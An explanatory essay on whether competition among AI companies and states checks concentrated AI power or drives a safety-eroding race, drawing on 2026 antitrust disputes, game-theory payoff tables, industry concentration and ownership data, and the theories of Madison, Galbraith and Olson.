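# Does rivalry among powerful corporations and states check the concentration of AI power or accelerate racing?

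## What is the dispute about?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the leading AI companies should slow down together, and the heads of Anthropic's main rivals quickly agreed. Parts of a joint slowdown would need an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for new regulation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request moat-digging, meaning building defences around companies that are already on top.

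Both sides of that exchange were talking about rivalry, meaning conflict or competition between parties strong enough to harm or block one another. The companies wanted less of it because each feared what the others would do while it slowed down, but the officials wanted to keep it because a company with strong competitors can less easily dominate others. AI companies, media companies and governments now compete with, sue, regulate and threaten one another, and people who think about AI policy disagree about whether this is good for the public.

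### Two views of rivalry

On one view, rivalry protects the public because no company or government can gain unchecked power while strong rivals resist it. The danger is that the rivals merge, collude or lose. Competition enforcers tend to think this way, as do defenders of dispersed power in the tradition of James Madison and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Gail Slater, who then headed the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, made the case in a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*. Slater worried that the preferences built into a few AI models would spread through many products, and that the resulting control over speech could exceed that of the big internet platforms. Slater's remedy was competition, so that people who dislike one model can choose another. Slater also welcomed the speed that competition brings: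 "Races are won, and records are broken, through rivals pushing each other."

On the opposing view, this pushing is the danger. Each developer gives up some safety for speed because a rival might otherwise get ahead, and everyone ends up facing a risk that nobody would have chosen. Researchers who build formal models of AI races tend to hold this view, and many people inside the companies share it. In July 2026, senior staff of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Much of the pressure is financial. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. The companies have to earn a profit on that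 investment, which requires outpacing their competitors.

The two camps can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the United States was "blessed" to have at least five leading AI developers, whose models overtake one another on some test every week. An antitrust enforcer would see this as evidence that no developer dominates, while someone worried about racing may infer that no developer can spend an extra month on testing without falling behind.

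Many people think rivalry both checks the concentration of AI power and accelerates racing. Amodei warns of a commercially driven "race to the bottom", yet describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies. A Law360 story headlined *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer has also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. These positions are consistent because concentrated power and hastily built systems are separate dangers, and the same rivalry could reduce one while increasing the other.

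### Power concentration, checks and racing

Power concentration means that a small group gains so much economic, political or military power that others can no longer constrain it. A company can be very large without meeting this definition. By Slater's account, Google illegally monopolised internet search for more than a decade before a US court ordered it, in September 2025, to share data with qualified competitors, including AI companies. Google is still under constraint because it has to obey the order, but the constraint was slow to arrive.

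A check is anything that lets one party stop, expose or penalise another party's use of power. Examples include court orders, leaked documents, export bans and competing products that customers can switch to. Slater praised antitrust for stepping in only after illegal conduct has taken place, and only against the company responsible. Waiting is reasonable when the harm is a high price or a start-up shut out of a market, since a court can often put such things right afterwards. It is less reassuring when the harm is an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, because there may be nobody left who can put that right.

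Racing means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than the developer would choose if its rivals also took a slower and more careful course. For example, a company is racing if it would willingly spend three more months on tests if its rivals did too, but skips them because its rivals won't. A company that hurries because it thinks its product is harmless isn't racing in this sense, since it would hurry even if it had no rivals. Racing is hard to observe because identifying it requires knowing what a developer would have done if its rivals had acted differently.

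### Who the rivals are

The frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI models, compete by selling similar products to many of the same customers. In August 2026 Ferguson pointed to near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). These developers can also lose customers to open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so anyone with the hardware can run the models. Mills notes that open-weight models can be cheaper to run.

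Companies also come into conflict with states. In late September 2026, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, news broke that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harms to consumers (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). States compete with each other too, above all the United States and China.

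These pairings interfere with one another. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) explains that the Trump administration has regulated AI companies lightly in the hope that American AI will surpass China's. Here rivalry between two states weakens a check on the companies inside one of them. Companies can also use the state against each other. Ferguson complained that established developers want regulation because it would keep newcomers out. So the presence of many rivals doesn't show that power is safely dispersed.

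### Contests for one prize, and conflicts between different kinds of power

It is more useful to sort rivalries by whether moving faster helps a party win than by who the parties are. In a contest for one prize, rivals want the same thing and arriving earlier helps to win it, as when two companies or two governments compete for leadership in AI. In a conflict between different kinds of power, one party can block another without racing it. For example, a newspaper publisher that sues a developer for copying its articles relies on a legal right, and building its own language model would not strengthen that right. A regulator who demands test results is in much the same position.

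A contest for one prize rewards speed, but conflict between different kinds of power doesn't necessarily. This is the main reason to distinguish them, because the arguments that rivalry checks power and that it causes racing may often be about different rivalries.

However, "need not" is weaker than "does not". The court that ruled against Google wasn't competing with it, but the order gave AI companies what Slater called "a leg up", and so strengthened a contest already under way. Huamani reports that four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The subscribers object to the agreement, but not to unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows without any promise that rivals will. Their lead lawyer fears that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies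 govern its safety. If the subscribers win, a court that has no stake in the race will have helped to keep it going.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A developer might choose speed even if it would prefer that everyone took care. The standard explanation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

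In a simple example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each choose either care, which means slower work and more testing, or speed. They compete for a market worth 12 points, and more points are better. If both make the same choice, each gets 6. If only one chooses speed, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each developer that chooses speed also adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and that added risk subtracts 2 points from A and 2 from B.

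| | B chooses care | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses care** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A chooses speed** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 6 points by taking care and 8 by choosing speed. If B chooses speed, A gets 0 from care and 2 from speed. A does better with speed whatever B does. B can reason in the same way, so without either making a mistake, they end up with 2 points each when they could have had 6.

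The argument depends on the assumption that a developer gains more from going faster than it loses from its own share of the added danger. In the table, a company that switches from care to speed always gains 4 points of the market and loses 2 points to risk. Its rival also loses 2 points to risk, but the switcher doesn't bear that loss. People outside the two companies don't appear in the table, though a catastrophe would reach them too. The greater the reward for coming first, the more danger a developer will accept. President Trump plainly stated the idea that the winner takes everything in a post that Mills quotes: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" If the faster developer did take all 12 points, a switch to speed would gain it 6 points of the market instead of 4.

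Now suppose a catastrophe would do more harm, so that each developer who chooses speed lowers both developers' payoffs by 5 points. Against a careful rival, A gets 6 from care and 5 from speed. Against a fast one, A gets −3 from care and −4 from speed. Care is now the better choice whatever B does, so the dilemma disappears without any agreement or law. But this requires developers to believe in the danger and to bear the harm themselves, and a company can't lose more than everything it has, however much everyone else loses.

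In this last version, two fast developers are twice as dangerous as one. Suppose instead that one fast developer is enough to create the whole risk, which takes 5 points from each. Against a careful rival, A still does better with care, 6 to 5. Against a fast rival, A loses the 5 points either way and gets 1 from speed and −3 from care. Each developer now does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it arguably fits Martin's description better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance that the rival will slow down doesn't help, because A does better with speed even against a careful rival, so something has to bind A as well.

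A check can make care the better choice. If a regulator imposed a common rule on all developers, with a fine of 3 points for choosing speed, the payoff from speed in the original table would fall from 8 to 5 against a careful rival and from 2 to −1 against a fast one. Care would then have the higher payoff in both cases. The regulator would need no AI models of its own. Customers who paid a premium of 3 points for care would have the same effect, which is roughly what Amodei's race to the top requires.

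The two developers do best when both take care, but if they privately agree to do so, they may gain joint power over everybody outside the agreement. Defenders of dispersed power would point out that the table also leaves out this effect. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the standards and the speed limit.

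### What would count as evidence

If rivalry protects the public, there should be cases in which a rival stopped, exposed or penalised a powerful party before the damage was past repair, and in which nobody else was likely to do so. It would count against this view if rivals could have blocked an abuse but instead joined in or made a private settlement that left everyone else unprotected. A large number of competitors proves little either way, because what matters is whether they can and do resist one another.

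If rivalry causes racing, developers should cut tests, bring releases forward or drop safety promises when a competitor closes in, and should do less of this when competitors are few or far behind. A developer that did these things just as much with a long lead would be evidence against the claim, because its haste would have some other cause, perhaps optimism or a need for cash. It would also help to know which kind of rivalry was involved in each case, since a lawsuit that restrains a developer is little evidence of what happens when another developer joins the race.

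Testimony from both sides should be treated with caution. A company that blames competition for its haste may want an exemption from antitrust law, and an antitrust enforcer who praises competition is professionally committed to it. Dated records are better evidence. They can show when a rival released its model, how many weeks a developer then spent testing its own, and whether the wording of the developer's safety policy changed.

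## How concentrated is the AI industry, and how independent are the rivals?

Rivals can check one another only if there are several of them and none depends too heavily on another to oppose it. The number of strong competitors varies widely between parts of the AI industry. Independence is harder to judge, because companies that compete to build the best models also own shares in one another and rent one another's computing power.

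An AI product depends on four layers of business. Chip companies design and manufacture specialised processors. Cloud companies install the processors in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power to train and run models, and application companies build the models into products. Google works in all four layers, although other companies manufacture its chips.

### The four layers

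Nvidia leads chip design. It took in $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, and $75.25 billion of that came from data centres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026). AMD and Broadcom offer alternatives, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. But nearly all of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, for their most advanced chips. TSMC relies on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits.

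Three companies dominate cloud computing. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon had 28% of a $119 billion world market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. For the second quarter of 2026, CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts their combined share at 67%, with Amazon down two points in a year and Google up two. Newcomers can still enter the market. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI computing, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, putting it in the top ten with just over 1% of the market.

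Among the frontier developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Google and Meta offer their models inside much larger businesses, so estimating revenue shares for this layer would involve a lot of guesswork. In the chip layer, Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the spring was more than four times Anthropic's revenue in the summer.

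Applications are the easiest layer to enter, since a small software company can rent a model instead of training one. The developers compete here too, with products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, and cloud companies resell models that others have built. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each pay it at least $100,000 a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these customers can leave at any time. But existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much in September 2026 as a year before.

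### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% contributes sixteen times as much as the firm with 10%.

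If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the shares would be 40, 30 and 30 and the index would rise to 3,400. The FTC and the Justice Department issued merger guidelines in 2023, and Ferguson kept them in force when he took over the FTC in 2025. Under these guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The merger in the example would meet both conditions.

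Cloud computing is less concentrated than its reputation might suggest. The squares of the three largest market shares, 28%, 21% and 14%, add up to 1,421. If no other provider has more than 5%, the remaining 37% of the market adds at most 185 points, for a total of about 1,600. By mid-2026 the market was probably closer to the threshold, because the top three shares added up to 67%, which contributes 1,496 points if the shares are equal and more if they are not.

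This calculation has two weaknesses. Cloud revenue includes spending on websites, databases and much else unrelated to AI, and the market for the very large chip clusters that frontier developers need may be more concentrated. The index also treats each firm as a separate competitor, so it doesn't reflect whether Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power.

### How close the leading models are

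Test results give some idea of how easily a competitor could overtake the current leader in sales. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 points, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equaled about four months of progress.

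Anthropic held that lead for about a week. On November 17 Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that keeps its own index, placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the day after Epoch's report it covered another release, Google's Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, but up to the summer of 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months.

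Leads this short give customers a choice between models, as Slater wanted, but they also discourage developers from pausing. A developer that paused for two months in the autumn of 2026 would probably have lost first place, and perhaps second. Epoch AI can only score models that outsiders are able to test, however, so the gaps between developers' unreleased models might be larger.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the American leaders by some months. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without restrictions on its use. A model a few months behind is good enough for a lot of ordinary work, and once people have downloaded it, the developer can't take it back. Open-weight models therefore limit what the leaders can charge or demand for routine tasks. They are less useful to customers who need the best model available, and they don't help customers who lack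 the hardware to run them.

### Who owns, supplies and funds whom

Anthropic's ties are unusually well documented because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its main contracts. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon also lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 in return for notes that it can exchange for shares at about $2 or $5 each, compared with the $83 the public paid. Exchanging all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8%, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026).

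The same companies rent computing power to Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic must pay each company, whether or not it uses the capacity. All three companies also develop their own AI products.

| Cloud company | What it owns of Anthropic | What Anthropic must pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4% | at least $121.3 billion |
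| Amazon | 14.6% | at least $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | shares from a November 2026 private sale | at least $44.9 billion |

These three contracts make up less than a third of Anthropic's commitments, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion. Much of the rest also goes to companies with a financial interest in Anthropic. In the private sale, seven suppliers bought $26 billion of its shares, including $10 billion each by Google and Nvidia and about $1 billion by Broadcom. Broadcom also offers Anthropic $42 billion of credit at 9% interest to help pay for the computing equipment Broadcom supplies, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

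OpenAI and Microsoft depend on each other even more visibly. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% in October 2025. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox. An analysis of Microsoft's filings, described in August in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), traced about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft would suffer badly if OpenAI failed, which may be one reason it now sells computing to Anthropic and owns some Anthropic shares.

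Nvidia spreads its money even more widely. It backed a €3 billion funding round for the French developer Mistral three days before news broke of its plan to invest in Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO*). A chip seller does best when several developers have the money to keep buying chips, so it doesn't need any particular one to win.

Outsiders can't easily trace all these connections. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its partners told the US securities regulator and counted eighteen ties. Both sides named each other in only four. One of the four links Anthropic to SpaceXAI, which builds competing models.

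### How a shared owner or supplier changes the motive to compete

Google's current 13.4% stake in Anthropic slightly weakens its motive to compete with Anthropic. Suppose Google could win a customer from Anthropic that would bring $100 million in profit to whichever company served it. If Google owned no part of Anthropic, it would gain the full $100 million. With its current stake, Google would also lose $13.4 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of $86.6 million. If it owned half of Anthropic, the net gain would be only $50 million.

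Google might also lose as a supplier if it takes customers from Anthropic, which would then need less computing power. But under their fixed contracts, Anthropic owes Google a minimum payment even if the machines stand idle, so Google can take those customers and still receive that payment. Google's interests as a rival and as a supplier still conflict if Anthropic would otherwise have bought more than the minimum, or if it loses so many customers that it can't pay.

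None of this weakens Anthropic's own motive to compete, because Anthropic doesn't share in Google's profits. Its big investors also can't simply order it to hold back. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The seven founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. The suppliers' leverage comes from their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on promised money and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

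Large technology companies can also create competition by investing in each other's rivals. Training a frontier model costs so much that few start-ups could pay for it without a very rich backer. If Amazon and Google had refused to fund Anthropic, there might be one fewer frontier developer today, and OpenAI would have a weaker opponent. Anthropic has also avoided relying on a single supplier by renting computing capacity from all three major cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans data centres of its own.

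The ties may do more to weaken rivalry as a check than to slow the race. A company could hesitate to expose the misconduct of a rival it rents from, or one in which it owns billions of dollars of shares. Yet the same contracts reward speed. Rijo reports that Google could make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. A developer with such bills can't easily give up several months of growth. But the share sale left Anthropic with about $117 billion, enough to cover those bills for more than a year, so it could afford some delay.

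### What the FTC found, and what followed

The US government has looked closely at these ties once. In January 2024 the FTC demanded confidential documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, and its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). At that time Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Google's November 2026 share purchase alone was about four times its total investment up to then.

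The staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies shares and, to varying degrees, part of the developers' revenue, rights to be consulted, and exclusive or preferential treatment. Developers had to spend a large portion of the money they received on their investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". This requirement lowers the investor's risk because much of the investment comes back as sales.

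The staff were concerned about three possible harms. A cloud company might limit the computing power available to developers other than its partner. Contracts and technical differences between clouds might make it hard for a developer to leave. And the cloud companies could see confidential information, including how their partners build models and how much customers spend, and might use it to develop competing products. This last concern bears most directly on independence, since a company is poorly placed to surprise or resist a rival that can see its plans. But the staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and they gathered no evidence from companies after September 2024.

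Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented from part of the study in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) and became the agency's chairman within days. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the study's significance uncertain that August (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). Other enforcers had stepped back by then. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its request that the court in the Google search case make Google sell its AI investments. The same month, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained enough control. Ferguson has since shown some concern about the layers beneath the models, and Broadband Breakfast reported in August 2026 that he saw the antitrust risks "upstream".

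### Which layers have real rivals

One way to test whether a supplier is a gatekeeper is to ask where customers could go if it refused to serve them. A customer who lost access to one AI application could usually switch to another within days. A company that Anthropic cut off could turn to OpenAI or Google for a model of similar quality, or run an open-weight model that performs somewhat worse. Suppliers of both applications and models therefore face real rivals, though there are only a handful at the frontier.

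Cloud computing has three strong competitors and some fast-growing smaller ones, but a frontier developer would find it slow and expensive to switch providers. The new provider, like the old one, would probably build competing AI products. In chip design Nvidia is far ahead, yet the largest buyers have alternatives. Anthropic already uses chips from several designers, and AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as deliveries of AMD chips reached agreed milestones, which suggests that AMD has to compete for orders.

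Advanced chip manufacture is different because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC, which no other manufacturer could quickly replace at the same scale. TSMC builds no frontier models, so it has little reason to favour one developer over another. But a government able to halt shipments from TSMC or ASML would have leverage over nearly every frontier developer at once, however fiercely they compete.

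## How can conflict between powerful parties protect everyone else?

Two powerful parties can fight without benefiting anyone else if they are fighting only over who gets to exploit the public. Anyone who argues that rivalry protects the public therefore has to explain how. James Madison offered an explanation for government, John Kenneth Galbraith for markets, and the economist Mancur Olson for the origins of democracy.

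### Ambition, bargaining power and stalemate

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), written while Americans were deciding whether to adopt their Constitution, Madison argued that outside limits would not stop one branch of government from absorbing the powers of the others. The people in each branch needed "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments". The veto gives a president the means. The motive comes from tying officeholders' ambition to the powers of their offices. A president who defends the presidency also defends a personal position, so the arrangement does not depend on anyone caring about liberty.

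Madison thought each branch of government needed both the means and the motive to resist the others. A president with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Judges and presidents could not resist a legislature that controlled their pay, because their independence would be "merely nominal". By this standard, the cloud companies that own part of Anthropic have ample means to resist it, but their stake weakens their motive. Madison also treated rivalry as a second line of defence, after the government's dependence on the people, which he called the "primary controul".

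Galbraith applied a similar idea to business in *American Capitalism* (1952), whose central chapter is reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). He argued that in industries with a few giant sellers, the "countervailing power" of strong customers and suppliers had largely replaced competition, the restraint economists had traditionally looked to. He thought this power tended to appear wherever it was needed, because a firm's monopoly profits give the people who deal with it a reason to organise and a gain to share if they succeed. In the early 1920s American steelworkers still worked a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour shift every fortnight. In Galbraith's view, the steel companies' power ultimately brought the steelworkers' union into being.

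Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why anyone who overthrows a dictator would not become the next one. Ruling alone is very profitable, and the subjects rarely rise up together, because each rebel bears the full risk of rebelling and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Olson argued that democracy emerges where, by an accident of history, no leader can overpower all the others. The leaders can keep fighting, with heavy losses, or agree to tolerate one another. Once at peace, they gain from making contracts with each other, so they want courts that none of them controls. They can also accept elections, since each group can ally with others to keep any one group from winning every time.

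Olson's main case is England in 1689. The civil wars had produced no lasting winner, and no faction was strong enough to set up a new autocracy after the Stuart king's defeat. The factions settled on a Parliament that included them all, an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights. The settlement protected the factions that made it, but most people still could not vote. Other groups won the vote only gradually, as they became harder to suppress and there was more to gain from dealing with them.

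A stalemate between rival leaders doesn't always lead to power sharing. Olson noted that if each leader can hold a separate territory, the result may be several small dictatorships. Power sharing is more likely when the rival groups live mixed together, so that nobody can split off a territory and rule it alone. The commercial equivalent of small dictatorships would be a market with several AI companies whose customers couldn't leave. No company would dominate the others, but each could treat its own customers as it liked.

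### Four ways to check a rival

These accounts contain four different mechanisms, which work under different conditions.

The simplest way is blocking, where one party withholds a vote, permission, business or legal consent that another needs, because it expects to lose by agreeing. Galbraith described how the big retail chains did this to manufacturers. A chain could make the goods itself, but more often it kept the manufacturer guessing about its next order. Manufacturers had built production schedules around those orders, so the fear of losing them was enough to bring prices down. Blocking helps outsiders when the blocked move would have hurt them too, unless the powerful party can buy the blocker off.

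A rival can also expose misconduct. Madison hoped that the private interest of each official would be "a centinel over the public rights", a sentinel who raises the alarm for selfish reasons. A competitor is often well placed to do this, because it employs people who can recognise a false claim and it gains if the other party loses the public's trust. But exposure leads to punishment only if somebody else, such as a court, a regulator or a large group of customers, acts on it. Rivals are also unreliable witnesses, because they have a motive to exaggerate and tend to keep quiet about faults they share.

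Third, rivalry can give customers and staff somewhere else to go. They don't need to prove wrongdoing or win anyone's sympathy to leave, and the possibility that they might leave can improve how they are treated. Galbraith contrasted the steel companies' customers, who could buy from another mill, with their workers, who usually couldn't move and needed work. This protection doesn't help people harmed by a company they neither buy from nor work for, because they have no relationship to end.

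Of the four mechanisms, this one is the most closely tied to racing. A competing developer is a real alternative only if its models are nearly as good, so it has to keep up to remain one.

The last mechanism is bidding for public support. Olson assumed that democratic politicians are as selfish as dictators and will try to buy a majority with other people's money. He argued that the majority would still do less damage than a dictator, because its members also earn a living in the economy they are taxing. If the tax rate that raises the most revenue is one-third, the last dollar of tax collected at that rate shrinks national income by three dollars. A dictator taxing at that rate loses one dollar of revenue from the shrinkage and breaks even. A majority that earns a third of national income loses that dollar and another dollar of earnings, so it does better to stop at a lower rate.

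The same arithmetic shows why it matters whose support the rivals need. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. It therefore bears less than one cent of each dollar of damage it causes, so it has reason to keep asking for favours until the damage is at least a hundred times its gain. Two companies competing for the support of most voters would have to offer something that most people want, but they could compete for one official's favour without doing so.

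### Who gains when giants bargain

A pricing example shows how much it matters whether anyone has to compete for outsiders. A producer makes a good for 20 a unit and sells it through shops whose only cost is the wholesale price. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the shop price and Q is the number of units sold, so customers buy 40 units at a price of 60.

Suppose first that the producer is a monopolist and the shops compete with each other. Competition forces the shops to sell at the price they paid, so the producer in effect chooses the shop price, P. It earns P − 20 on each of 100 − P units. Its profit is zero at a price of 20, where there is no margin, and at 100, where there are no sales. It is greatest halfway between, at 60.

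If a single powerful retailer replaces the shops, customers pay more than they did when they faced one monopolist, even though the retailer might seem to be the countervailing power they need. The retailer's best shop price is halfway between the wholesale price and 100. The producer expects this, and its best wholesale price is still 60. The retailer then charges 80, so the shop price includes a monopoly margin for each firm.

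If the retailer is strong enough to push the wholesale price down to cost, it sets the shop price halfway between 20 and 100, so customers again pay 60. The whole monopoly profit has moved from the producer to the retailer. But if the shops join together to buy at cost and still compete for customers, the shop price falls to 20.

| | Wholesale price | Shop price | Units sold | Producer's profit | Retail profit |
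|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly producer, competing shops** | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |
| **Monopoly producer, monopoly retailer** | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| **Monopoly retailer buys at cost** | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
| **Shops buy jointly at cost and compete** | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, conflict between powerful parties helps outsiders only if someone has to compete for them. The monopoly retailer keeps half of every reduction it wins, because when the wholesale price falls by 10, its most profitable shop price falls by only 5, whereas competing shops have to pass on all 10. So the most a powerful retailer can do for customers is restore the price they would have paid without it.

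The second row shows that dispersed power isn't always good for the public. It is the only row in which two firms share the profit and neither controls the other, yet its customers pay the most, because each firm raises its price without counting the sales that the other loses. Olson described a more violent version of this problem. Where many roving bandits compete to steal, nobody has any reason to produce, and people may be better off under one settled bandit who taxes them regularly and drives the others away. This doesn't justify dictatorship, since the settled bandit still takes as much as possible. But breaking up power can leave outsiders worse off if they get no influence over those who hold it afterward.

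### Stigler's objection and the evidence on buyer power

Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, lists George Stigler's *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954) among the early criticisms of Galbraith's book. Stigler objected that Galbraith had given no good reason to expect a contest between two giants to eliminate monopoly profits instead of just redistributing them. The third and fourth rows of the example show the difference between these two outcomes.

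Galbraith's answer for retailing was that anyone with a little capital could open a shop, so even the largest chain had to keep its prices low or lose business to newcomers. But this answer relies on competition between sellers, which Galbraith said countervailing power had largely replaced. Half a century later, he conceded that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

Most later models support Stigler. Dobson and Waterson (1997), in *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices*, studied retailers that negotiate with a monopoly supplier and found that having fewer retailers lowers shop prices only if customers regard the shops as very close substitutes. In a more general model, Gaudin (2017) found that concentration among retailers often lowers the prices they pay, but generally not the prices they charge. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, cites a 2019 study of mergers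 between middlemen by Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti. They concluded that few markets are likely to meet all three conditions needed for such a merger to lower consumer prices: the suppliers face little competition, the middlemen sell in a highly competitive market, and the merging firms are not close competitors.

Galbraith's theory also assumes that large buyers can get discounts. Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, tested this with the wholesale prices of 132 antibiotics sold in the United States between January 1992 and August 1996. They compared chains of four or more drugstores with independents. A drugstore has to fill whatever prescription the customer brings in, so it can't refuse to stock a patented drug without losing the sale. Once the patent expires and several companies make the drug, the drugstore can choose among suppliers. This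 difference let them separate the effect of a buyer's size from the effect of having alternatives.

Size alone did not get drugstore chains a discount. On patented drugs, they paid 0.2% more than independent drugstores, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When drugstores had some choice of supplier, the chains' discount was never more than about 2%. Hospitals paid about 8% less than drugstores for patented antibiotics and about 15% less for generics. For branded antibiotics that had lost their patents, Ellison and Snyder put the hospital discount at 33%. Hospitals can require their doctors to prescribe from a list of approved drugs, so a manufacturer that charges too much can lose the whole hospital's business. The data omit secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely than drugstores to receive, so the true gap may have been wider.

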